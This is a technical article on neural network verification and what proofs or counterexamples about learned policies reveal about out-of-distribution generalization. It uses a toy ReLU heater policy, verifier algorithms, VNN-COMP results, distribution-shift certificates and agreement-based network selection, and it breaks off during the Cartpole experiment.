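# Formal verification results as evidence about out-of-distribution generalization

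## What a verifier proves, and what counts as outside the training distribution

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement in every case within a specified range. Engineers first applied it to hardware and conventional software. Since the 2010s, researchers have also applied it to neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted during training rather than from rules a person wrote. A program called a verifier takes a trained network and a requirement. It may prove that the requirement holds for every input in a chosen region, find an input that breaks it, or run out of time.

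Much of the interest in such proofs comes from the problem of generalization, the ability of a network to handle inputs that were not in its training data. Testing can check a sample of these inputs, while a proof covers all of those that lie in the region the verifier checked. The restriction to that region matters a great deal, as even a very small network can show.

### Policies and the data that shape them

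A policy is a learned function, here usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to an action. For example, the agent might be a robot that reads distances from a laser scanner and then goes forward, left or right. Many policies come from reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024, *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*). Training adjusts the network to raise the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

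The training distribution is how likely each input was to occur during training. In reinforcement learning, these probabilities depend partly on the policy, because its actions help determine which states come next. For example, a robot that learned early to avoid walls has little experience of being close to them.

Now take a policy with one input and one output:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1)

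ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the most common building block in the networks that verifiers handle. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Suppose that x is how many degrees a room is below its target temperature, and f(x) is the heating power, where a negative value means cooling. Suppose also that x stayed in the interval [0, 1] throughout training. On that interval the second ReLU outputs 0, so f(x) = x, and a colder room gets more heat.

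Past one degree, the second ReLU switches on and the formula becomes 2 − x, so the heating weakens as the room gets colder and stops at two degrees. At three degrees, f(3) = 3 − 4 = −1, so the policy cools a room that is already three degrees too cold. Training never penalised this because it never included a room that cold. The example is heavily simplified, but Amir and colleagues describe the same pattern in real networks. Networks that learn to copy a number or add a few numbers often do well on the range they were trained on and much worse outside it.

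### New proportions and new inputs

People use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for two different situations. Suppose the training readings are spread evenly over [0, 1]. If the owner moves the heater to a draughty house where nearly every reading lies between 0.9 and 1, the distribution is new, but training included many readings like these. If instead a window breaks and the reading jumps to 1.5, the input itself is outside the range seen in training.

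Some inputs are not clearly inside or outside the training distribution. Amir and colleagues distinguish a mismatch between the training and operating distributions from inputs that the finite training set represents poorly, such as rare corner cases. For example, a reading of 0.999 might be possible in training but so rare that it had no influence on the weights.

An input is outside the training distribution if it lies in a region that training didn't cover. Being absent from the training data isn't enough, since even a million readings from [0, 1] miss almost every number in that interval. The covered region is easy to see with one input variable, but not with many. Verifiers usually work on boxes, which limit each variable separately, and a box with limits taken from the training data will contain many combinations that never occurred in training. For example, it could include a high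 speed with a sharp turn when the training data had each only without the other. A verifier can therefore check OOD inputs without anyone having planned it.

### The query and its verdicts

A verification query has three parts: the network, a precondition that fixes the input domain, and a postcondition on the output. By convention, the postcondition is the negation of the property the engineer wants to prove. To check that the heater never cools, the engineer asks whether any x in the domain makes f(x) negative. SAT, short for satisfiable, means that such an x exists, so the property fails, and the result includes that x as a counterexample. UNSAT means that no such x exists, which proves the property.

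For the heater, the verifier returns UNSAT on [0, 1] and [0, 2] and SAT on [0, 3], with x = 3 as a counterexample.

The proof on [0, 1] gives no information about f at x = 3. The simpler policy g(x) = ReLU(x) equals f everywhere on [0, 1], so anything a verifier can prove about the outputs of one on that interval also holds for the other. But g(3) = 3 and f(3) = −1. A longer run or a better verifier would not help, because f and g are identical on the interval being checked.

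Training contained no readings between one and two degrees, but the proof on [0, 2] covers all of them with the same certainty as the familiar ones. The verifier works from the weights and the domain, not the training data, and whoever writes the query decides how far the domain extends beyond training. However, the proof shows only that the power is never negative. At x = 1.9 the policy supplies a power of 0.1, which satisfies that property but would leave the room cold.

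A verifier is sound if its proofs are never wrong, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every property that is true. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes fails to prove a true property, so the lack of a proof is not evidence of a fault in the policy. Soundness is normally a claim about an algorithm, and a program that implements the algorithm can still return a wrong verdict because of a bug or a rounding error.

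### One decision or a whole trajectory

The verification discussed so far concerns single decisions. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification. It checks whether the policy picks an unacceptable action for any input in the domain, but not what happens afterward. Closed-loop verification, which they call multi-step, checks whole trajectories of the policy running in a model of its environment.

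The heater example shows the gap between them. If the room loses 0.6 degrees every minute and regains half of whatever power the policy supplies, the next reading is x + 0.6 − f(x)/2. From one degree below target, the next readings are 1.1, 1.25, 1.48, 1.81 and 2.32, where the policy starts to cool the room. The step-wise proof on [0, 2] was correct throughout, but the policy's own weak heating caused the trajectory to leave that domain.

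In a better insulated room that loses only 0.4 degrees a minute, any reading in [0, 1] leads to another between 0.4 and 0.9. The readings therefore stay inside [0, 1], which gives a closed-loop proof that the heater never cools, for this room and these starting points. The proof depends on the figure of 0.4 as much as on the network. Marzari and colleagues note more generally that a policy can be robust at every step and still fail because errors add up over a long run. Closed-loop analysis also takes much more computation, and all but one of the formal methods in their overview table are step-wise.

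### How verifiers reach a verdict

Verification is hard because of the ReLUs. Each is either active (it passes its input on) or inactive (it outputs 0). Once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network is a linear formula, and a standard method such as the simplex algorithm can quickly decide whether a violation exists. The heater has two ReLUs, which gives four combinations of states. On [0, 3] the first ReLU can always be treated as active, which leaves two cases. Up to x = 1, the formula is f(x) = x, and there is no violation. From x = 1, it is f(x) = 2 − x, which is negative beyond x = 2, so the solver returns a point there. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations, so checking them all works only for tiny networks.

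*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) postpones most of these splits. The algorithm keeps a tentative value for every quantity in the network and lets these values temporarily violate some of the ReLU equations. It then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after five repairs have failed to settle it. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

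The verifier Reluplex was tested on ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, to turn the position and speed of another aircraft into steering advice. Earlier certification had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out faults between the sampled points. One property requires that the score for "clear of conflict" stay below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this property for 41 of the networks in about 110 hours in total, and timed out on the other four.

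Bound propagation instead gives up exactness and pushes a range of values through the network, layer by layer. The crudest version treats every quantity as an independent interval. On [0, 2], the first ReLU of the heater lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so f lies between 0 − 2 = −2 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to settle the property, because the method ignores the fact that both ReLUs depend on the same x.

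Linear relaxation keeps that dependence. A ReLU is unstable if its input can be either negative or positive over the domain. If the input of an unstable ReLU ranges from l to u, its graph lies on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses this construction. For the second ReLU on [0, 2], the input x − 1 ranges from −1 to 1, so ReLU(x − 1) ≤ x/2. Therefore f(x) ≥ x − 2·(x/2) = 0, which proves the property without splitting into cases.

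| Input domain | True minimum of f | Lower bound from intervals | Lower bound from linear relaxation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 | UNSAT |
| [0, 2] | 0 | −2 | 0 | UNSAT |
| [0, 3] | −1 | −4 | −1 | SAT, at x = 3 |

In larger networks even linear bounds are often too loose to be conclusive, since a lower bound below 0 may reflect a real violation or only the slack in the method. Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem into pieces and bounding each one. It can split the input domain or, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes, split on the two states of an unstable ReLU. The choice matters even for the heater. If the verifier uses plain intervals and keeps halving [0, 2], the piece next to x = 2 always gets a lower bound of −h, where h is its width. The true minimum is exactly 0, so this bound approaches 0 but never reaches it. A single split on the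 state of the second ReLU is enough to prove that f is never negative, because f(x) = x on one side and 2 − x on the other, and neither is negative there.

The families overlap. For example, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) treats Reluplex as a form of branch and bound. Tools that combine linear bounds with branching and run on graphics processors now outperform the other methods. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) reports that bound-propagation tools have won every recent edition of the field's annual competition.

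### Why the problem is NP-complete

No verifier completely avoids the explosion of cases. For ReLU networks and linear properties, deciding whether any input in the domain violates the property is NP-complete. This means that every yes answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and that every other problem in NP can be translated into this one. A method that was always fast here would therefore be fast for all of NP, and nobody has found one.

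Katz and colleagues argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard by translating 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem, into a verification problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c)) equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. "Not c" is written as 1 − c. The network has one such unit per clause and adds up their outputs. The formula can be satisfied exactly when some choice of 0s and 1s makes the sum equal the number of clauses, so a verifier that can decide this can also solve 3-SAT.

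The original proof had gaps. Network inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the construction needs an extra component to rule out values far from both 0 and 1, but the printed component also allows 0.5. Katz and colleagues also used the violating input as the short certificate without showing that one with a manageable number of digits always exists. Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired both halves of the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. Their certificate lists which ReLUs are active, which leaves only a linear problem to solve. They also proved that the question stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. The problem becomes tractable if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, so the difficulty lies in choosing which ReLUs are active.

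Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but no comparably short check is known for every UNSAT answer. A reader must therefore either trust the verifier or go through a record of its search, which can be enormous.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, however, and practical instances are often much easier. In the 2026 competition, four tools solved all 100 random 3-SAT formulas, which had up to 100 variables and were encoded as ReLU networks.

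### What verifiers handled in 2026

That competition, VNN-COMP, is the best public measure of scale. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, listed thirteen, which faced 3,618 queries about 553 networks. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. Vibecheck, which its team built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second. A deliberately minimal entry that searches for counterexamples and tries linear bounds, but never branches, settled 1,551, so nearly half of the queries could be settled without branching.

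The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. They included fully connected networks, convolutional and residual image classifiers, and small vision transformers. A few of the benchmarks give an idea of the spread:

| Benchmark | Network | Parameters | What the queries ask | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | Is the controlled system stable over a region of states? | 80 of 80 |
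| cersyve | Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | Does the certificate hold over the whole bounded state space? | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | Fully connected | 13,000 | Is the advice acceptable over a range of encounters? | 186 of 186 |
| ViT | Vision transformer with two or three layers | 68,000–76,000 | Does the label survive small changes to every pixel? | 123 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 | Convolutional image classifier | 138 million | Does the label survive changes to one, several or all pixels? | 18 of 18 |

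Verifiers have become faster on the ACAS Xu queries since 2017. These queries once took anywhere from seconds to days, or never finished. Three tools have now settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per query.

Parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The tools finished the 138-million-parameter classifier but struggled with far smaller transformers. On 60 queries about robustly trained image classifiers, including some chosen because α,β-CROWN had previously failed to solve them, the best score was 38. One benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters, but they take only two inputs and many of their weights are zero. Difficulty also depends on the width of the domain and the number of ReLUs that remain unstable over it. Still, many policies are too large for any of these tools, so their developers have to rely on testing.

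For the question of generalization, the content of the queries matters more than the size of the networks. Most queries concern local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same after small changes to one example, often an image from a standard test set. In the transformer benchmark, each pixel may change by up to 1/255 of its range, which is one step of brightness in an ordinary digital image. According to its proposal, the cersyve benchmark stands out because its domain is an entire state space, whereas most others cover only small disturbances around data samples or part of the state space. Its systems have between two and six state variables. Another benchmark explicitly addresses distribution shift, with 72 queries about handwritten digits, but a second neural network generates the shifted images, and the only shift it models is a slant.

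The competition also mostly leaves out the environment. The exceptions, LSNC-ReLU and cersyve, build a model of the system's dynamics into the network under test. For the heater, a typical query covers the interval from 0.49 to 0.51, around the training reading 0.5. Verifiers can also check [0, 2] or [0, 3], and routinely do so for small policies, but only when someone specifies the wider interval.

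## Theory: what follows about a new distribution from a proof or a counterexample

A proof covers a region of inputs, while generalization depends on how often a policy fails under a new input distribution. The proof's relevance to generalization therefore depends on how much of the new distribution's probability lies inside that region.

### The coverage bound

Suppose a verifier has proved a property for every input in a domain Ψ (psi), and let Q be the distribution of inputs in some new setting. Any input that breaks the property must lie outside Ψ, because the proof rules out all the others. Therefore

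Q(property fails) ≤ Q(input lies outside Ψ)

where Q(…) stands for a probability under Q. The training distribution does not appear in this bound at all. Take the heater, whose power is provably never negative on [0, 2]. If a cold spell puts 3% of readings above two degrees, the policy cools the room on at most 3% of readings. If the spell only makes readings between one and two degrees common, the bound is 0.

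The proof alone cannot give a tighter bound, because the heater policy f fails on the full 3%. The simpler policy g(x) = ReLU(x) passes the same check and never fails.

Most policies make many decisions in a row. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. If the chance of being outside Ψ is 0.001 at each step, the chance of a violation during a 300-step episode is at most 300 × 0.001 = 0.3. At 1,000 steps the bound reaches 1 and is useless. To guarantee at most one failed episode in 100 with 300-step episodes, the chance per step would have to be about 1 in 30,000.

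The union bound holds however the exits from Ψ are related. If they were independent, the probability of at least one exit in 300 steps would be 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 0.26, which is only slightly below the bound of 0.3. Clustering can lower the probability much more. If the robot spends each episode either entirely inside Ψ or entirely outside it, a chance of 0.001 per step means that only one episode in a thousand is affected.

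The chance per step is easy to misestimate because the policy's own actions help to produce Q. In the earlier example of the draughty room, the readings stay below two degrees for four minutes and pass it in the fifth, so a log of the first four minutes would contain no exits. Retraining also changes Q, so a statistical safety guarantee whose threshold was estimated from one policy's trajectories may not hold for the next policy. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) addresses this by adding an offset to the threshold, on the assumption that the change of policy can worsen the score from any given starting state by only a limited amount.

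A closed-loop proof bounds the risk over a whole run without adding up the risk at each step. In the better insulated room, readings that start in [0, 1] stay there as long as the room loses no more than 0.4 degrees a minute. The chance that the heater cools the room at any time during a winter is therefore at most the chance that the readings start outside [0, 1] plus the chance that the room ever loses more than 0.4 degrees a minute. Marzari and colleagues list such mismatches between model and environment among the field's open problems.

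### From one counterexample to a region of failures

A counterexample is a single point, which usually has probability zero. But a ReLU network is continuous, so a clear violation at one point implies violations nearby. How far they extend depends on the Lipschitz constant L, which is the function's steepest slope. Moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L·d. The heater's slope is 1 up to one degree and −1 after that, so L = 1.

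Suppose the property requires f(x) ≥ 0, and the verifier returns a counterexample x\* that violates it by a margin m, so f(x\*) = −m. At any input closer to x\* than m/L, the output differs from −m by less than L·(m/L) = m, so it is still negative. The policy therefore fails throughout a ball of radius m/L around x\*. For the heater, x\* = 3 and m = 1, so the policy must fail everywhere between 2 and 4 degrees, and its failures do begin at exactly 2 degrees.

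In a large network this ball can be tiny. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) notes that L becomes extremely large in deep networks. With m = 0.1 and L = 1,000, the radius is 0.0001. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) points out that computing L exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so engineers often have to use an upper estimate, which makes the guaranteed ball even smaller.

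Even a ball of reasonable radius may have almost no probability when there are many inputs. For example, if a policy has 30 inputs, each scaled to [0, 1], and its failures fill a cube with sides of length 0.1, the cube takes up 0.1³⁰ = 10⁻³⁰ of the domain. If Q were uniform over the domain, a policy that had made a million decisions a second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have hit the cube. The largest ball that fits inside the cube has about 5 × 10¹³ times less volume.

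But real inputs are rarely spread evenly. If a robot measures 30 laser distances in a room it knows, all 30 depend on three numbers, two for its position and one for its heading. Failures that cover a tenth of each number's range would take up a thousandth of the possible situations. Yet if the robot keeps getting stuck in a corner where these failures occur, it might spend most of its time there. So a counterexample alone is compatible with almost any failure rate under Q.

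Some failure regions are so thin that testing is unlikely to find them. *SoundnessBench* (2024) contains networks with planted counterexamples that strong search methods miss. In one convolutional network and one vision transformer from the benchmark, these points lay on average only 0.00026 and 0.00073 from the decision boundary, respectively, measured by the largest change to any one input value.

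It would be more useful to know the whole set of inputs in Ψ on which the property fails. With Γ (gamma) for this set,

Q(Γ) ≤ Q(property fails) ≤ Q(Γ) + Q(input lies outside Ψ)

and a proof is the case in which Γ is empty. Marzari and colleagues review methods for computing Γ. The exact problem is #P-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. In their comparison, an exact method took 6,352 seconds on an aircraft collision-avoidance task. PREMAP, a method that settles for part of the set, found 90.8% of it in under 13 seconds. On three control tasks it found between 75% and 79%. These percentages don't take Q into account, so the missing part could still contain most of the failures that happen in practice.

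Many counterexamples are also inputs that no sensor would produce. For networks that read handwritten digits, *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that counterexamples to a property over all possible images were often random noise. The verifier returned recognisable digits once the query also required the image to resemble the data, as measured by a second network trained to reconstruct the data. *VeriFlow* (2024) restricts the search to likely inputs by using a network that models the data's probability density. These restrictions make counterexamples more relevant to familiar conditions, but they remove from Ψ the unusual inputs that a proof about generalization should cover.

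### What no proof supplies

How often inputs will fall outside Ψ depends on the setting in which the policy runs, so a better verifier would not help determine it. Engineers can widen Ψ, or make the system hand over control whenever an input falls outside it, which is easy to check if Ψ is a box. But they still need data or an argument about the new setting to know how often inputs will fall outside Ψ.

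Nor can a verifier check that the property is the right one. Written out in full, the coverage bound for actual harm has an extra term:

Q(harm) ≤ Q(input lies outside Ψ) + Q(input lies inside Ψ, property holds, harm occurs anyway)

The proof does not limit the last term. Suppose a robot provably never drives forward when its scanner reports an obstacle within 20 centimetres. If the laser passes through a glass door, the scanner reports five metres of free space. This input is well inside Ψ, and the property still holds when the robot hits the door.

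Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, write that behaving "as desired" is "fraught with ambiguity". They illustrate formal specification with an office robot that must keep visiting two offices and never enter a busy conference room. A proof that the robot meets this specification assumes that the label "busy" is correct. If the label came from a camera, unfamiliar light could make it wrong, and the robot could then satisfy the formula but still enter the room during a meeting.

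The property is harder to write for unfamiliar inputs. For ordinary readings, an engineer can compare a proposed rule with recorded data. For a reading 40 degrees below target, the engineer has to extrapolate, as the network does, and can also get it wrong. Running the heater at full power seems right for a very cold room, but such a reading more likely comes from a broken sensor, in which case the heater should switch off.

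### Certificates for a bounded change of distribution

Other guarantees don't require a fixed domain. They bound how much worse performance can get than it was when measured on the training distribution P, for any distribution Q within a stated distance of P. These bounds apply to averages, so unlike a verifier's proof they allow some failures. How far they extend beyond the training data depends on how they measure distance.

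Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new distribution Q from the original distribution P. This is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the ratio of Q's probability to P's. It is infinite if Q includes inputs that are impossible under P. A finite limit on this divergence therefore allows familiar situations to occur in new proportions, but excludes situations that could not occur under P.

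Their method learns a distribution π over policies, from which the robot draws one at random. Let N be the number of training environments, such as obstacle courses, and let each run have a cost between 0 (success) and 1 (failure). If KL(Q‖P) ≤ B, then with probability at least 1 − δ

expected cost under Q ≤ B + ln( M + (e − 1)·√[ (KL(π‖π₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ] )

Here M is the average of e^cost over the training environments and over policies drawn from π. The prior π₀ is a distribution over policies that the designer fixes before seeing the environments. The bound also assumes that the training environments are independent draws from P and that the designer can compute a policy's cost in each one, usually by simulation. The probability 1 − δ is over the random draw of training environments.

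The square-root term accounts for the error from learning on limited data. It shrinks as N grows and increases as training moves π further from π₀. The term B accounts for the distribution shift, and more data does not reduce it.

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot that had to cross a field of cylinders without hitting any. The average radius of the cylinders was 0.49 metres in training and 0.60 metres in the test, which gives a KL divergence of at most 0.0819. The guarantees below come from a tighter numerical version of the formula.

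| Training environments | Guaranteed success rate after the shift | Estimated actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 72.4% | 91.9% |
| 1,000 | 76.2% | 92.0% |
| 5,000 | 80.3% | 91.8% |
| 10,000 | 81.5% | 92.0% |

Much of the remaining gap comes from the breadth of the guarantee, not from slack in the mathematics. The guarantee covers every Q within the limit, including one that favours exactly the courses on which the robot crashes. If a fixed policy crashes on 5.5% of the training courses, roughly the rate measured for the ordinary policy, such a Q could raise the crash rate to about 17% without exceeding a divergence of 0.0819. Making the cylinders slightly larger raises it far less.

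Weber and colleagues use the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 only if P and Q have no inputs in common. Q can therefore include some inputs that P does not while the distance stays below 1. Their certificate needs only the mean and variance of a bounded loss, so it treats the model as a black box and works for image classifiers far too large for most verifiers.

For a classifier that makes no errors on P, and with unlimited data, the certificate bounds the error rate at ρ²(2 − ρ²), where ρ is the largest distance allowed. Suppose Q draws a share q of its inputs from outside the set P can produce, and the rest from P. The squared distance between P and Q is then 1 − √(1 − q), and setting ρ to this distance makes the bound exactly q. This is the coverage bound with Ψ as the set of inputs P can produce.

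One of their experiments comes close to this case. In training, the colour of a handwritten digit indicated its class, and in a growing share of the test images the colours were swapped. The classifier had learned to rely on colour and failed on the swapped images, so the certificate was quite tight. The certificate also held for 100,000 random changes to the mix of classes in other datasets, but with a clear gap between the certified bound and the classifier's actual performance.

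The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance by which inputs must move to turn P into Q. If every heater reading rises by 0.3 degrees, the distance is 0.3. New inputs are no obstacle as long as they are close to old ones. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L, then for every Q within distance ρ

average loss under Q ≤ average loss under P + L·ρ

A steep network thus gets a weak guarantee. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, derive a sharper version by searching for the most damaging small change to each training example. This search is tractable for smooth networks when the changes are small, but NP-hard for ReLU networks. In their experiment on synthetic data, the certificate was almost tight near the level of robustness reached in training, but the plotted curve omits the term for statistical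 error. They also concede that the full bounds "may be too large" for security-critical use. In a later comparison by Weber and colleagues, this certificate quickly became vacuous as the shift grew, no longer excluding even the worst possible loss.

Kumar and colleagues avoid relying on the network's Lipschitz constant by adding random noise to its input. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, a shift of size ρ lowers accuracy by at most erf(ρ/(2√2·σ)), where erf is the error function. If ρ is half of σ, accuracy falls by at most 20 percentage points. They apply this to changes of colour, brightness and saturation in small photographs, and measure distance by the settings of the transformation instead of by pixels. The certificate therefore covers large visible changes, but only of the chosen type. They leave shifts such as weather to future work.

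Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, add the Wasserstein penalty L·ρ to a PAC-Bayes bound for controllers. L now depends on the controller, so training can reduce it. They tested the method on a simulated system with two state variables and a ten-step horizon, and shifted the average disturbance. The ordinary PAC-Bayes bound failed at every training set size, while the new one held. The new controller also performed better after the shift. But they chose a test shift within the certified distance, and the theory assumes a linear system whose equations are known. The theory covers unfamiliar disturbances but not errors in the model itself, which they leave for later work.

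All of these certificates need the size of the shift as an input, much as the coverage bound needs the probability of leaving Ψ. Weber and colleagues say that estimating the Hellinger distance from realistic data is largely an open problem. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) offers a guarantee for shifts in actions or inputs "provided the shift can be quantified". Measuring the shift is easiest when it comes from updating the policy, since the designer knows how likely the old and new policies are to take each action. When the world changes instead, the corresponding probabilities may be unknown.

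### Verdicts as evidence

People often infer more from a verdict than these bounds guarantee. An engineer who sees that a policy satisfies a demanding property may trust it more on inputs outside Ψ, or in respects the property doesn't cover. This can be reasonable even though it isn't a deduction, because the verdict can be informative without being conclusive.

The likelihood ratio measures how informative a pass is:

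likelihood ratio = (share of good generalizers that pass) / (share of poor generalizers that pass)

The definition of a good generalizer must not refer to the verified property, or the argument is circular. For example, a good generalizer could be a policy that reaches its goal in at least 90% of trials in new environments. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a policy is good after it passes verification are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probability that a good policy passes to the probability that a bad one does.

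Suppose 90% of policies that generalize well pass a verification check, and 30% of those that generalize poorly do. Good generalizers are then three times as likely to pass, so a pass raises a policy's chance of generalizing well from 50% to 75%. They are one-seventh as likely to fail (10% versus 70%), so a failure lowers that chance from 50% to 12.5%.

A proof and a counterexample can differ in how much evidence they provide about generalization. Suppose a property is so strict, and covers such a wide domain with so many inputs, that only 5% of good generalizers and 1% of poor ones satisfy it. A proof then has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favor of good generalization. A counterexample has a ratio of 95/99, so it is almost no evidence of poor generalization, because good networks also fail somewhere in a space that large. It can still be useful for repairing the network.

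If Q stays inside Ψ and the property captures everything that matters, no poor generalizer can pass, so the ratio is infinite. In this limiting case, we can deduce from a pass that the policy generalizes well to Q. If every policy passes, the ratio is 1 and the verdict carries no information. For example, checking that the heater never cools doesn't distinguish f from g on [0, 1], where both pass, but it does on [0, 3], where only g passes.

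The ratio depends on both the property and the policies being compared. If developers start training policies to satisfy the property, more policies that generalize poorly may pass, which would make the same proof weaker evidence. Estimating the ratio requires a group of policies with both a verification verdict and measured performance in new conditions, such as verified controllers that someone has also tested on real robots.

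Amir and colleagues use a verifier to check whether independently trained networks agree on every input in a domain. They infer that networks that agree will generalize to all distributions over that domain, but only "according to our hypothesis", which is that correct policies resemble one another while faulty ones go wrong in different ways. The verifier can prove the agreement but not the hypothesis. Two copies of the heater policy f agree on every input, yet both cool a room that is three degrees too cold. The value of agreement as evidence therefore depends on how often separately trained networks end up with the same fault, which has to be measured by experiment.

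## Controlled experiments: predicting generalization from proven agreement between policies

Networks that perform equally well in training can behave very differently elsewhere, even when they differ only because of random choices made during training. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that score about equally well on data like the training data. The heater policies f and g, which are identical on [0, 1], are an example of such networks.

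D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determines the random parts of training, such as the initial weights. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

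Other failures are structural, meaning that the training data themselves favour a wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. Retraining with a new seed would not fix this, because the ink did predict the diagnosis in the training photographs. Comparing copies trained with different seeds should therefore expose many failures caused by underspecification, but few structural ones.

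### Turning agreement into a score

In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (2023), Amir, Maayan and colleagues based a method for selecting networks on such comparisons, and they extended the study in 2024. Their method keeps the networks that agree most closely, on the premise that good networks resemble one another while each bad one "is unsuccessful in its own way". They call this premise the "Karenina hypothesis", after the opening of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*.

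The method starts by measuring how far apart two networks can get. Given a distance d between outputs, the pairwise disagreement threshold (PDT) of networks N₁ and N₂ over a domain Ψ is the smallest α for which

d(N₁(x), N₂(x)) ≤ α for every x in Ψ

To find this threshold, Amir and colleagues join the two networks into one that feeds the same input to both and returns both outputs. They then use the verifier to check whether any input in Ψ makes the outputs differ by at least α. The threshold is at least α if the verifier returns SAT and lower if it returns UNSAT. Each result halves the remaining range, which initially runs from 0 to a maximum the designer supplies.

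For the heater policies f and g on [0, 3], the largest difference is 4, at x = 3. With a starting maximum of 10, the first query tests a difference of 5 and returns UNSAT. The next two test 2.5 and 3.75 and return SAT, and the fourth tests 4.375 and returns UNSAT. The threshold must therefore lie between 3.75 and 4.375.

A network's disagreement score is its average PDT with the other k − 1 networks in the pool:

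DS(Nᵢ) = (1 / (k − 1)) · Σ PDT(Nᵢ, Nⱼ), summed over all j ≠ i

Suppose a third policy is h(x) = 0.9·ReLU(x), which heats slightly less than g. On [0, 3], the PDT is 0.3 for g and h, 4 for f and g, and 3.7 for f and h. The scores are 2.15 for g, 2.0 for h and 3.85 for f, so f is the outlier and the procedure removes it first.

In each round, the procedure by default removes the quarter of the pool with the highest scores, then recomputes the scores within the smaller pool. It stops when the remaining scores are nearly equal, or after a set number of rounds. Amir and colleagues also tried a largest-gap rule, which sorts the scores and removes every network above the widest gap between neighbours. A combined rule applies whichever of these two rules removes more networks in that round.

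For two of the benchmarks, Cartpole and Mountain Car, they replaced the plain difference between outputs with a narrower measure, because good and bad policies may push in opposite directions. This measure takes the largest difference over inputs where both outputs are zero or positive, does the same for inputs where both are zero or negative, and keeps the smaller of the two. But the formula as printed leaves out the inputs on which one policy pushes left and the other right. A low value therefore doesn't prove that two policies agree throughout the domain, whereas a low plain difference does.

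### The benchmarks

In each experiment, Amir and colleagues trained many networks that differed only in their random seed and discarded any that did poorly under training conditions. They then chose a wider input domain and ran the selection procedure on it with Marabou, a sound and complete verifier. Finally, they measured how every candidate performed in new conditions, drawn from that domain but not used by the selection procedure.

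In Cartpole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. It observes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. In training, the cart started near the centre of a platform that ran from −2.4 to 2.4. In testing, it started in the middle of a platform that ran from 2.4 to 10 or from −10 to −2.4. The physical task was the same, but nearly every position reading was new. Across 20,000 test runs, only 5 of the 16 policies did well. After seven rounds, the procedure kept 3 policies, all of them among those 5.

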